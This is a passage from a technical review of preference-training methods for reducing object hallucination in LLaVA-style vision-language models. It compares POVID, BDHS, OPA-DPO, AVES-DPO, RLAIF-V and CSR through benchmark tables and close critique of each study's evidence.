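Amirloo and colleagues at Apple found that POVID's ranking against other preference datasets depended on dataset size. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B, a stronger successor to the usual base model, on POVID, RLHF-V and VLFeedback separately. With the full datasets, POVID scored highest on MMHal-Bench, narrowly ahead of RLHF-V (3.16 against 3.15, on a scale from 0 to 6). When they cut each dataset to 5,000 examples, POVID fell to 2.93, level with VLFeedback and well behind RLHF-V's 3.25.

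The choice of prompts also matters. In another experiment, GPT-4 inserted errors into preferred answers from VLFeedback, first for prompts from nine datasets and then, by the same procedure, only for prompts on which LLaVA had already trained. With the second set, the score fell from 3.33 to 2.96 on a modified MMHal-Bench in which the judge, GPT-4o, is also given the image. The researchers modified the benchmark after disagreeing with about a fifth of the original judge's scores that they checked.

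POVID also had different side effects on the stronger base model, LLaVA-1.6. On LLaVA-1.5, Zhou and colleagues found that it slightly improved the score on MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning and knowledge, from 30.5 to 31.8. On LLaVA-1.6, the full POVID data lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.9 to 40.6, although the POPE score rose from 86.4 to 88.1. With 5,000 examples, MM-Vet fell only to 43.4. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that these datasets contain too little of the specialized knowledge that a stronger model would need to improve on MM-Vet. Injection can still reduce hallucination in a somewhat better model. But LLaVA-1.6 dates from January 2024, and the result is weak evidence about models that start with far fewer errors.

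### Changing only the rejected answer

A fairer test keeps the prompts and preferred answers the same and changes only the rejected ones. Amirloo and colleagues ran one with a method they call bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS). Both BDHS and POVID's second stage make the model being trained generate text without a proper view of the image, but only BDHS lets it write whole phrases.

First, BDHS hides most of the image from the language model. It blocks each of the visual encoder's vectors independently with probability 0.99, so only about one in a hundred stays visible. This removes less information than it might seem to, because LLaVA-1.6 encodes much of an image redundantly.

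Next, BDHS splits the preferred answer into sentences and cuts each at a random point. The model completes each sentence from there:

$$\tilde y_{k,2}\sim\pi_\theta\big(\cdot\mid\tilde x,\;y_{w,<k},\;y_{w,k,1}\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the prompt with the mostly hidden image, $y_{w,<k}$ is the preferred answer before sentence $k$, and $y_{w,k,1}$ is the part of sentence $k$ before the cut. Suppose the preferred caption is "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and the cut comes after "is". The model might write "sitting on a bench". The next sentence again continues from the preferred answer, so the error doesn't carry over into the rest of the response. If a sentence begins with yes or no, BDHS swaps the word half the time, because the model can often guess the rest of the answer from that word.

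Finally, a separate model measures how similar the result is in meaning to the preferred answer. If they are too similar, BDHS tries again with a new mask and new cuts. After four failures, the model writes a whole answer freely, still with most of the image hidden. About three quarters of the answers differed enough on the first attempt.

For the main comparison, Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 of POVID's examples and kept its preferred answers. They ran DPO on LLaVA-1.6-7B using GPT-4V's errors, BDHS errors, or both as the rejected answers. LLaVA-Bench rates answers to open questions for helpfulness, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the model mentions in a detailed caption.

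| Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| GPT-4V's injected errors | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| BDHS, written before training | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.58 |
| BDHS, written during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 74.09 |
| GPT-4V's errors and BDHS during training | 88.38 | 2.81 | 84.01 | 74.00 |

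Errors written by the model being trained gave better results than GPT-4V's errors on POPE, by about half a point, and clearly better results on LLaVA-Bench and recall. On MMHal-Bench, they gave worse results when the model wrote them in advance and about the same results when it wrote them during training. The lead of 0.06 in the second case is a total of about six points over 96 answers, so changing two ratings could produce it. Higher recall may have lowered the BDHS models' scores on this benchmark.

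A second comparison gave similar results. The preferred answers were LLaVA-1.5-7B's best answers from VLFeedback, and the errors came from either GPT-4 or BDHS. Training on BDHS errors again gave a higher POPE score (88.10 against 87.52) and recall (72.43 against 70.13), but a lower MMHal-Bench score (2.87 against 3.01). This time it also gave a lower score on LLaVA-Bench.

How the errors are produced seems to matter at least as much as which model writes them. Amirloo and colleagues also tried BDHS with a noisy image instead of a hidden one, and the MMHal-Bench score dropped to 2.48. Many of the rejected answers then mentioned that the picture was blurry. When they hid the image but let the model write freely instead of following the preferred answer, the score was 2.51. The trained model wrote the rejected answers in all of these runs, yet the scores range from 2.48 to 2.99, and the 2.93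 from GPT-4V's errors falls within that range.

Amirloo and colleagues also tested POVID's noise procedure by adding it to GPT-4V's errors. The procedure had helped in Zhou and colleagues' ablation, but here it lowered the MMHal-Bench score from 2.93 to 2.64 and recall from 71.80 to 69.39, and POPE barely changed. Amirloo and colleagues blame the token-by-token guesses, which can corrupt half of a two-token noun and produce nonsense that the model would hardly write anyway. If so, a model can pick every token of an answer and still produce an error it would never make. The difference between the two results might also come partly from the loss, because Amirloo and colleagues followed POVID's released code, which averages two separate DPO losses, while the published formula puts both rejected answers into one loss.

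These results don't fully test Yang and colleagues' argument, because BDHS errors aren't strictly the model's own. The model makes them with nearly all of the image hidden, in the middle of a sentence it didn't write. With the whole image in view, it might name the cell phone correctly every time. A stricter test would use mistakes from the model's ordinary answers and keep the preferred answers the same, but the ordinary answers would also differ from the preferred ones in length and style, which would complicate the comparison. Small differences between methods also deserve little trust, because Amirloo and colleagues searched over learning rates, numbers of epochs and other settings and reported the best result for each method.

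Another of their comparisons supports the designers' case for editing a correct answer. VLFeedback's rejected answers were written by various models and ranked lower by GPT-4V. Replacing them with GPT-4's corrupted copies of the preferred answers raised the MMHal-Bench score from 3.00 to 3.33 and LLaVA-Bench from 83.10 to 86.65, but POPE fell slightly and MM-Vet fell from 43.21 to 37.98. Few if any of the rejected answers in either set came from the model being trained, so the gain on open questions presumably came from the closer match between preferred and rejected answers.

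### Are injected errors too easy to spot?

Amirloo and colleagues also showed LLaVA-1.6-7B the image, question and both answers from preference pairs and asked which answer was better. Its choice matched the label for 93% of POVID's pairs, 82% of RLHF-V's and 79% of VLFeedback's. So the model could already distinguish most of GPT-4V's corrupted answers from the originals before any preference training. This is consistent with the concern that a model has little left to learn from injected errors. But judging is easier than writing, and a model may recognize a mistake that it would still make. LLaVA had also seen POVID's preferred answers in its earlier training, so it may have chosen them because they were familiar.

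The clearest warning comes from reward models that Amirloo and colleagues trained to score answers. One built from LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained on POVID's pairs ranked 99% of held-out POVID pairs correctly, but only 24% of RLHF-V's. One trained on RLHF-V ranked 86% of RLHF-V's pairs correctly and 12% of POVID's. Guessing would give 50%, so each model had learned something that usually led to the wrong choice on the other dataset. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the models probably learned to recognize edited text, since the preferred answer is the original in POVID and the edited one in RLHF-V. A model could rank POVID's pairs almost perfectly by choosing the unedited answer, without looking at the image, but the same rule would fail on RLHF-V.

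Reinforcement learning with the POVID reward model made the trained model's answers collapse, while training was stable with one trained on VLFeedback. DPO has no separate reward model, but the same shortcut would lower its loss too. LLaVA-1.6 evidently learned more than this shortcut from POVID's pairs, since its POPE score and recall both improved.

Amirloo and colleagues found that the quality of the errors matters too. Performance dropped when they replaced GPT-4 with a less capable language model, and also when they separately added giveaway sentences such as "This response is factually incorrect" to the rejected answers, though they give no figures. This supports a graded version of Yang and colleagues' objection, in which an injected error teaches less the easier it is to dismiss. Amirloo and colleagues consider an error realistic if a person can't spot it without seeing the image.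 The fishing poles in POVID's boat caption would meet that standard even if LLaVA would never have mentioned them.

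## How large is the gap, and what happens when it is closed?

Amirloo and colleagues kept the preferred answers fixed and changed the rejected ones. Three other studies do roughly the opposite. In all three, the trained model writes the rejected answer, and the researchers change either who writes the preferred answer or how familiar the model is with it before DPO starts. Two of the studies also measure how far another model's answers are from what the trained model would write. All three use the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, so their results may not carry over to newer models, which already make fewer errors.

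### Making the corrections familiar first

Yang and colleagues propose a method called OPA-DPO (OPA stands for "on-policy alignment"). LLaVA first answers 4,800 prompts about images. The researchers sample these answers at random from LLaVA's more likely tokens, so the answers contain the errors it makes by itself. GPT-4V then receives the image, the prompt, LLaVA's answer and a reference answer. It scores each sentence of LLaVA's answer from 1 (completely wrong) to 4 (accurate) and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.

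In the alignment step, Yang and colleagues first fine-tune LLaVA for two epochs on the corrected answers and the reference answers, which makes both more probable. They then run DPO for four epochs, with the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model. LLaVA's original answer is the rejected one, and the corrected and reference answers are each preferred to it.

They call the reference answers "ground truth", but the answers come from the RLAIF-V dataset, where a judge had only ranked them above another model-written answer. GPT-4V's corrections aren't fully reliable either. In one example, LLaVA described a picture of a living room where someone is playing a video game, and mentioned a potted plant. GPT-4V replaced the plant with a vase of flowers on the mantelpiece and added a sentence about Christmas decorations. Yang and colleagues mark parts of GPT-4V's feedback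 on this picture as hallucinated.

Besides the anchor described earlier, the DPO stage uses an extra preference pair and a set of weights. The pair keeps the text the same but changes the image, training the model to find the correct answer more probable with the intact image than with 30% of the pixels masked. The weights are meant to concentrate training on the sentences with errors, but as printed, the weights for hallucination do the opposite, falling from 2.5 for an accurate sentence to 1.0 for a completely wrong one. The main result hardly depends on the weights, since removing them raised the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER only from 11.6% to 12.6%.

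### How far did the model move?

To see whether DPO had learned GPT-4V's corrections, Yang and colleagues took 200 answers that GPT-4V had changed a lot and computed their mean log-probability per token under each model. Plain DPO (without the alignment step) hardly changed these values, which is the more informative result. The full method clearly raised them, as expected, since the alignment step trains the model to reproduce corrections of this kind.

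They also measured how far the models had moved apart. At each position of a revised answer, both models predict the next token, and the KL divergence compares the two predictions. The average over positions is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_Q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big]$$

where $\pi_P$ and $\pi_Q$ are the two models. The table gives this average in nats, along with the largest value at any single position, both averaged over the same 200 answers.

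| Models compared | 7B, mean | 7B, largest | 13B, mean | 13B, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain DPO and the original LLaVA | 0.039 | 0.396 | 0.044 | 0.421 |
| fine-tuning only and the original LLaVA | 0.276 | 1.839 | 0.174 | 1.364 |
| full method and the original LLaVA | 0.371 | 2.288 | 0.261 | 1.944 |
| full method and its fine-tuned starting point | 0.025 | 0.161 | 0.036 | 0.349 |

The full method moved the 7B model nearly ten times as far from the original as plain DPO did. Yang and colleagues conclude that plain DPO can't close the gap, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

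But the last row of the table makes that explanation doubtful. DPO moved the model just as little when it started from the fine-tuned version, to which the preferred answers were already familiar. If unfamiliar answers had held DPO back, it should have moved the model further from this starting point, unless the model no longer needed to move. The learning rate is a simpler explanation. The fine-tuning ran at a peak rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and the DPO stage at $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of that. If plain DPO used the same low rate, it would probably move the model only a little, whatever the data.

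A small movement also doesn't mean the model learned little. The DPO stage of the full method moved the 7B model by only 0.025 nats per token, yet it halved the hallucination rate on AMBER. Avoiding a false object may require a large change at only a handful of positions, which barely affects the average over a whole answer.

### Distribution or extra training?

The ablation is stronger evidence than the distances. When Yang and colleagues used 4,800 prompts, the 7B model hallucinated in 22.6% of its AMBER descriptions without the alignment step and 11.6% with it, a difference of about 110 descriptions. But the alignment step is also two epochs of supervised training on better answers, which could reduce hallucination without making DPO work any better. The paper includes the numbers needed to check this, in separate tables.

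| Training | 7B AMBER rate | 7B coverage | 7B CHAIRs | 13B AMBER rate | 13B coverage | 13B CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.67 | 31.8 | 51.9 | 51.00 |
| fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.00 | 21.4 | 54.1 | 31.33 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.00 | 27.5 | 50.4 | 32.67 |
| fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.00 | 12.8 | 48.3 | 16.33 |

Fine-tuning alone accounted for about half of the full method's improvement on AMBER, or 11.5 of 23.1 points for the 7B model and 10.4 of 19.0 for the 13B model. It also raised coverage slightly, so the fine-tuned models didn't improve by describing less.

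More specifically, the theory predicts that DPO helps more after the alignment step than before it. But for the 7B model on AMBER, DPO removed 12.1 points from the original model's rate and 11.6 points from the fine-tuned model's, so the effects of the two kinds of training simply add up. The proportional cut was larger after fine-tuning (50% of a 23.2% rate, against 35% of a 34.7% rate), and this is arguably the fairer comparison because a lower rate is harder to reduce. On Object HalBench, however, even the proportional cut was no larger, at 54% after fine-tuning and 59% without it.

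The 13B model fits the theory better. Plain DPO cut its AMBER rate by only 14%, while DPO after fine-tuning cut it by 40%. On Object HalBench the cuts were 36% and 48%. Plain DPO on the 13B model also did slightly worse on AMBER with 4,800 prompts than with 2,400 (27.5% against 25.6%), so the extra corrections may not have helped it. There is some sign that familiarity helps DPO, mostly in the larger model, but much of the reported difference comes from the supervised training itself. These are also single figures, with no measure of variation between runs.

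More fine-tuning wouldn't have replaced DPO, though. Yang and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model hardly improved with more data, whereas the full method improved a great deal.

A cleaner control would give LLaVA the same amount of supervised training on answers that don't familiarize it with GPT-4V's wording, such as LLaVA's own correct answers, and then run DPO on GPT-4V's corrections. If the result were as good, familiarity with GPT-4V's wording would not explain the improvement.

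The alignment step also creates a mismatch in the rejected answers. LLaVA wrote them before the fine-tuning, and by the time DPO starts it has already stopped making some of those errors. Yang and colleagues' argument against injection implies that rejecting errors the model doesn't make should be of little use. The loss from this mismatch evidently wasn't large enough to cancel the benefit of the alignment step. Generating new rejected answers from the fine-tuned model would show how large the loss was.

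### Does the result hold up, and what does it cost?

Retesting has reproduced this result fairly closely, unlike POVID's results. Yu and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 11.4% on AMBER for the 7B model trained with OPA-DPO. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) reports 13.7%, compared with 36.8% for untrained LLaVA in the same test.

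In their abstract, Yang and colleagues claim that OPA-DPO achieves additional reductions of 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench over the previous best method, RLAIF-V. Neither figure follows from their results table, where RLAIF-V scores 16.2% on AMBER against OPA-DPO's 11.6%, and 16.00 for CHAIRs on Object HalBench against 13.00. On MMHal-Bench, RLAIF-V has the lower hallucination rate (38% against 45%), although the model being trained writes all the answers in its preference data.

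OPA-DPO also makes the model's answers more cautious. The 7B model's coverage on AMBER fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. On the hardest part of POPE, which covers plausible but absent objects, the model gave fewer "yes" answers, and more of them were correct (95.6%, up from 89.1%), but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. In one example, the fine-tuned 13B model's description of a picture of a young woman on the phone included the position of her hand and the bed behind her. After DPO, the description omitted both.

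Giving the masked-image pairs more weight can lower the hallucination rate while making the answers worse. When Yang and colleagues gave these pairs five times their usual weight, the 7B model's hallucination rate fell to 9.3%, the lowest in the paper. But a fifth of its answers got stuck repeating a word or phrase, and coverage fell to 43.5%.

### Letting the model write its own corrections

Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, close the gap by having the model write the corrections itself instead of teaching it to write like GPT-4V. Their method, AVES-DPO, depends on other models to find the errors.

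LLaVA first describes a photograph from COCO. A parser then turns the description into a list of objects, attributes ("a red car") and relations ("a dog under a table"). Two object detectors, YOLO and Grounding DINO, look for each object in the image, and their result is used if they agree. Otherwise, two larger vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL family check the image, and the object counts as real or hallucinated only if these two agree. The Qwen models also check the attributes and relations of the objects that passed. When one is wrong, they can suggest a replacement from a fixed vocabulary.

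LLaVA then receives the list of errors and removes or replaces the false parts of its description. Since this tends to leave a short text, LLaVA adds details it missed, without mentioning any object already found to be hallucinated. These additions can also be wrong, so the new description goes through the same checks. The 7B model gets up to three attempts and the 13B model up to five. If none passes, Lim and colleagues discard the example. Otherwise, the final description becomes the preferred answer and the first one the rejected answer. They then train the model with standard DPO for one epoch, using 5,200 pairs for the 7B model.

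Only the wording of the AVES-DPO data comes from the model, although Lim and colleagues say that the data comes from its "intrinsic knowledge". The detectors and the Qwen models supply the information about what is wrong, and sometimes about what is right. AVES-DPO is close to OPA-DPO in this respect, since both bring in outside information about the image but have LLaVA put it into its own words.

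### The gap before and after training

Before training on any pairs, Lim and colleagues compared two sets of corrections to the same 200 hallucinated descriptions, one set by GPT-4V and one by LLaVA-1.5-7B itself. With $\bar\ell(y)$ for an answer's mean log-probability per token under LLaVA, their measure is the margin

$$\mathcal{M}=\bar\ell(y_{\mathrm{corrected}})-\bar\ell(y_{\mathrm{initial}})$$

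A margin of zero means that LLaVA assigns the corrected answer the same probability per token as its original answer. The margins for GPT-4V's corrections were clearly negative, while those for the self-corrections centred near zero.

The second result could have turned out differently, because LLaVA was given a list of errors when it wrote its corrections, and those corrections could well have been improbable without such instructions. The first result probably overstates how unfamiliar a correction by GPT-4V has to be. Lim and colleagues asked GPT-4V to correct the description and then enrich it, which left much more room for GPT-4V's own phrasing than Yang and colleagues' request for minimal changes.

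They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,200 pairs of each kind. This is the most direct comparison of correctors in the three studies, and it produced the largest difference.

| Who wrote the preferred answers | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | AMBER rate | AMBER CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 51.4 | 14.8 | 32.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4V | 38.4 | 11.4 | 31.7 | 7.6 |
| the trained model | 12.2 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 3.3 |

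On AMBER, training on GPT-4V's answers achieved almost nothing, and the share of false objects even rose a little.

The distribution may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of answers also differ in how carefully they were checked. Every self-correction had to pass the detectors and the Qwen models. Lim and colleagues describe no such check for GPT-4V's answers, and in their own test on Object HalBench, GPT-4V put a false object into 29.0% of its descriptions. Some of its "corrected" answers must therefore have taught LLaVA new errors. Keeping only the GPT-4V answers that passed the same checks would have removed this difference.

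Coverage is the other complication. AVES-DPO lowered the 7B model's coverage on AMBER from 50.5% to 40.8%, so the model mentions about a fifth fewer of the objects that are really there. This drop is bigger than OPA-DPO's and must account for part of the lower hallucination rate. Lim and colleagues don't give the coverage of the model trained on GPT-4V's answers. If training on GPT-4V's enriched descriptions led it to mention more objects, that alone would have raised its hallucination rate.

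Their experiments with dataset size help here:

| Self-corrected pairs | CHAIRs | AMBER rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.4 | 32.5 | 50.5 |
| 600 | 38.6 | 23.2 | 48.3 |
| 1,300 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| 2,600 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 44.4 |
| 5,200 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 40.8 |
| 10,900 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 37.8 |

Training on 600 self-corrected pairs matched training on 5,200 GPT-4V pairs on Object HalBench (38.6 against 38.4) and beat it on AMBER (23.2% against 31.7%), while the model lost only about two points of coverage. Saying less therefore can't explain the whole advantage of self-correction. It seems to explain more of the gain as the dataset grows, because each increase in size lowers coverage further.

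Another result in the paper supports this. When LLaVA-1.5-7B used the verification procedure to correct its descriptions on Object HalBench, without any training, its CHAIRs fell from 51.4 to 40.2. The trained model scored 12.2. If it had only learned to write what it would otherwise write after correction, it should have scored closer to 40, though the training pairs were probably cleaner than those test answers because of the repeated checks. DPO can move a model well beyond the examples it learns from, and here it seems to have taught LLaVA to leave out anything doubtful.

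This caution hurt the 13B model more. Its score on MME, a broad test of perception and knowledge, fell from 1,528 to 1,364, mainly because it got worse at reading text in images and recognising celebrities. The 7B model's MME score rose slightly. On MMHal-Bench, the 13B model's hallucination rate rose from 54% to 58%.

Lim and colleagues measured the margins again after training. With self-corrections, the margins had become clearly positive, so the model now preferred the corrected answers. The paper contradicts itself about the margins after training on GPT-4V's corrections. Most are below zero according to the text, but they are centred near zero according to the figure caption. Either way, DPO on GPT-4V's answers left the model without a clear preference for them, in line with Yang and colleagues' log-probability test.

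### Replacing the model's own answers with ground truth

In the third study, *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu and colleagues let the model being trained write both answers and use a classifier to choose between them. The classifier is meant to find a preferred answer with no hallucinations, unlike a judge that only ranks answers.

The classifier is Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with an added layer that outputs the probability that an answer contains a hallucination. For training data, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered questions from the POVID dataset, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled 8,400 of the answers. DeepSeek-V3 can't take images as input, so it relied on COCO's list of the objects in each picture and POVID's correct answer. On new examples, the classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3's labels 90% of the time. The labels themselves may sometimes be wrong,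 because neither the object list nor the correct answer covers everything in a picture.

For each prompt, the trained model writes five answers, and the classifier uses the image and the ground-truth answer to estimate the probability that each one contains a hallucination. The answer with the lowest probability becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the highest becomes the rejected one. Yu and colleagues use the prompt only if these two probabilities fall on opposite sides of 0.5.

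Training has two rounds. The first, described earlier, uses ground-truth answers as the preferred ones and includes a small supervised term on those answers. In the second, the model from the first round writes new answers, and the classifier sorts them. Yu and colleagues also weight the pairs in this round. A pair counts fully if its two implicit rewards are equal, and its weight falls towards one half as they move apart in either direction. They reason that the model has already learned the pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin, while a pair it ranks wrongly by a wide margin may have the wrong label.

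The test of on-policy data used ordinary DPO with no weights in the second round. It kept the model's own hallucinated answers as the rejected ones and replaced only the preferred answers with ground truth from the dataset. A separate run kept the model's own answers but skipped the filter. All figures are for the 7B model.

| Second round of training | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
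|---|---|---|---|
| not yet run (after round one) | 48.67 | 14.55 | 50% |
| model's own preferred answers | 13.67 | 3.45 | 34% |
| ground-truth preferred answers | 24.33 | 7.20 | 48% |
| model's own answers, without the filter | 19.00 | 4.82 | 65% |
| model's own answers, with weights | 12.33 | 2.99 | 30% |

When trained with ground truth as the preferred answer, the model put a false object into 73 of the 300 Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 41 when trained with its own answers as preferred. On MMHal-Bench, the difference is about 13 of 96 questions. This is a cleaner comparison than Lim and colleagues' because both kinds of preferred answer should be mostly free of hallucination, and the rejected answers stay the same.

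The same table contradicts the strongest version of the theory. Training on ground-truth answers still halved CHAIRs from its level after the first round, so the model did learn from answers it wouldn't have written, though it learned less. Yu and colleagues had already trained the model on ground-truth answers in the first round, with a supervised term in the loss, which should have made such answers more familiar. This resembles a weak form of the alignment step in OPA-DPO, and it evidently didn't remove the disadvantage.

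That disadvantage has at least two possible explanations. The ground-truth answers may be too improbable to learn in a few epochs, or the model may lower the loss by learning to tell the two writers' styles apart. Neither problem arises when the trained model writes both answers, so the swap doesn't show which explanation is right. One could test this by having LLaVA restate each ground-truth answer in its own words. AVES-DPO does something similar, and its good results suggest that outside information about an image is useful if the wording is the model's own. Coverage might also play a part. Yu and colleagues don't report it for these runs, but their finished 7B model covers 48.6% of the objects on AMBER, three points below the original.

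Training on data that fits the model's distribution perfectly can still make it hallucinate more. The run without the filter had nearly twice as much data, all written by the trained model, yet its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 65%. That was higher than the rate with ground-truth answers and higher than LLaVA's 61% before any training. In many of the unfiltered pairs, the preferred answer contained a hallucination or the rejected one didn't.

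### What these measures miss

An answer can have a low mean log-probability because of its content or its style, and the mean does not separate the two. Suppose a 60-token caption has an average log-probability of −0.7. If someone corrects three words, and the model gives each new one a log-probability of −6, the average falls by 0.265. It falls by the same amount if another writer makes the same statements as the original in a style that lowers the log-probability by 0.265 per token throughout. Lim and colleagues' margin would be identical for both, although the corrected caption contains three words that the model would hardly ever choose and the restyled one contains no new information.

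The KL figures have a different drawback, which is that they do not measure the penalty that is supposed to block learning. Yang and colleagues compute them along GPT-4V's revised answers, whereas the penalty in the objective behind DPO averages over answers that the trained model writes. Two models could differ a lot in how they would continue GPT-4V's sentences and still write nearly the same captions on their own.

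Both measures are too coarse for injected errors, and neither study applies them to an injected answer. The trained model wrote all the rejected answers in the three studies, so their ablations bear on the claim that another model's correct answers are hard to learn. They don't settle whether "fork" is a better word to reject than "fishing pole". As with the umbrella caption, that depends only on the probability of the inserted words. For a phrase of several tokens, adding up the log-probabilities is better than averaging them. If the model gives "fishing" a log-probability of −8 and then "pole" one of −0.1, because little else is likely to follow, the average of about −4 makes the phrase look far more probable than it is. The distribution of these sums could then be compared with the distribution for false phrases in the model's own answers. A wide gap between the two would support the objection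 to injection, and a large overlap would undermine it.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, judge the realism of artificial errors by comparing them with three known tendencies of vision-language models, which are to name objects that often occur together, to rely on the preceding text instead of the image, and to hallucinate towards the end of an answer. They argue that misleading prompts and corrupted images fail to reproduce these patterns accurately, even when the model being trained writes the resulting text. But an error can fit these patterns without being one the model would make. A toaster added to the last sentence about a kitchen would fit all three, yet the model might never mention a toaster when describing that particular kitchen.

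## How can pairs be built from the model's own errors?

Developers can get the trained model's own errors just by letting it answer prompts. Building a pair from one takes more work, because they have to find the error and get a better answer to the same prompt. Most methods rank several ordinary answers from the model. Others make the task harder so that the model fails more often, and a few look for errors during training.

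### Ranking several answers

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have the model they are training answer each prompt several times, changing only the random seed, so that the two answers in a pair share a style and differ mainly in what they claim about the image. They also want to avoid feedback from commercial models such as GPT-4V, because they think it only passes on those models' abilities.

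To rank the answers, a small language model splits each one into separate claims, leaves out opinions, and turns every claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An external judge looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no". The score of an answer $y$ is minus the number of claims $c$ that the judge rejects:

$$S(y)=-\big|\{c\in y:\ p_{\mathrm{no}}(c)>p_{\mathrm{yes}}(c)\}\big|$$

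Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. False claims lower the score but true claims don't raise it, so a caption with three true claims beats one with ten true claims and one false one. To limit this bias toward short answers, Yu and colleagues drop pairs with very short preferred answers until the average length difference is less than a word. A preferred answer can still say less about the image than a rejected one of the same length.

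Training runs for four rounds, each with 4,000 prompts and new answers from the latest version of the model. With LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the judge, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs on Object HalBench fell from 54.5 to 10.5. OmniLMM, a 12B model, judged its own answers and its score fell from 19.4 to 4.5, so the judge doesn't have to be a stronger model. Making the data takes most of the time. For the 7B model, it took 48 hours on eight GPUs, against six hours for training.

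The judging method matters a lot. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs from several kinds of judge and had people check how often the preferred answer was at least as good as the rejected one.

| Source of the labels | People agreed | CHAIRs after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6 |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0 |
| one overall score per answer | 66.7% | 53.1 |
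| VLFeedback (GPT-4V ranks other models' answers) | 92.3% | 37.9 |

Training with overall scores achieved almost nothing, although LLaVA had written all the data. People agreed with VLFeedback's labels slightly more often than with OmniLMM's, but training on VLFeedback gave a worse result. That is what one would expect if answers from other models teach less, though it is only a hint because the two datasets presumably differ in other ways too.

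### Swapping in human corrections

A more direct ablation uses the prompts from RLHF-V, a dataset whose preferred answers are human corrections. According to Yu and colleagues, none of its answers came from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained this model on the original pairs, on pairs it wrote itself, and on pairs that combined the human corrections with the model's own rejected answers.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
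|---|---|---|---|---|
| human corrections | other models' | 28.5 | 12.3 | 76.4 |
| human corrections | trained model's | 25.7 | 11.8 | 73.3 |
| trained model's | trained model's | 10.1 | 4.7 | 80.1 |

The human corrections were more accurate than the model's own preferred answers, but using them made the result much worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that the corrections introduce superficial patterns that the model learns instead of the facts. Ground-truth answers also did worse than the model's own in the classifier study in the previous section.

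They also attribute RLHF-V's weak result to its errors being too unlike LLaVA's. The table gives this explanation less support. Between the first two rows, only the rejected answers change, from other models' errors to LLaVA's own, and CHAIRs improves by only 2.8 points while AMBER accuracy drops by 3.1. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to LLaVA's own errors, because each preferred answer in the original data is an edited copy of the rejected one, and the swap removes that match.

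Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that each model needs its own errors. They trained four other models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, on the pairs from OmniLMM's first round, in which OmniLMM wrote and judged everything. All four hallucinated less, and some improved more than OmniLMM had. The larger gains aren't surprising, since a weaker model has more errors to correct, and nobody compared them with what the same models would have gained from their own answers. Still, models can evidently learn from pairs written entirely by another model, and what the two answers have in common may matter more than whether the trained model wrote them.

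### Ranking with the model's own probabilities

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, also let the model being trained write both answers, but they rank sentences instead of claims. Much like Yang and colleagues, they argue that data from GPT-4 or from people doesn't reflect what that model tends to prefer, so it can easily tell the good answer from the bad one and learns little.

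In their method, CSR, the model writes several candidates for the next sentence. Each candidate $s$ gets a score

$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s)$$

where $R_T$ is the probability that the model gives the sentence. $R_I$ is 100 times the cosine similarity between the sentence and the image according to CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space (negative values count as zero). The search continues from both the best and the worst candidates until the answers are complete. The answer with the highest total becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest total the rejected one. After DPO, the new model repeats the procedure on the same 13,000 prompts, for three rounds in all.

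With $\lambda=0.9$, $R_T$ has almost no influence in the printed formula. $R_T$ is a probability, so it adds at most 0.1, and a difference of little more than 0.001 in cosine similarity outweighs that. Yet removing $R_T$ lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 72.39 to 67.49, compared with 66.61 before training, so the code presumably rescales the probabilities.

CSR lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs from 48.8 to 21.0. In the same comparison, POVID reached 35.2 and RLHF-V reached 29.7. A simpler method, in which LLaVA picks the better of two of its own answers, reached 24.0. This result is hard to reconcile with the poor result for overall scores in the RLAIF-V study, though choosing between two answers may be easier than grading each one separately.

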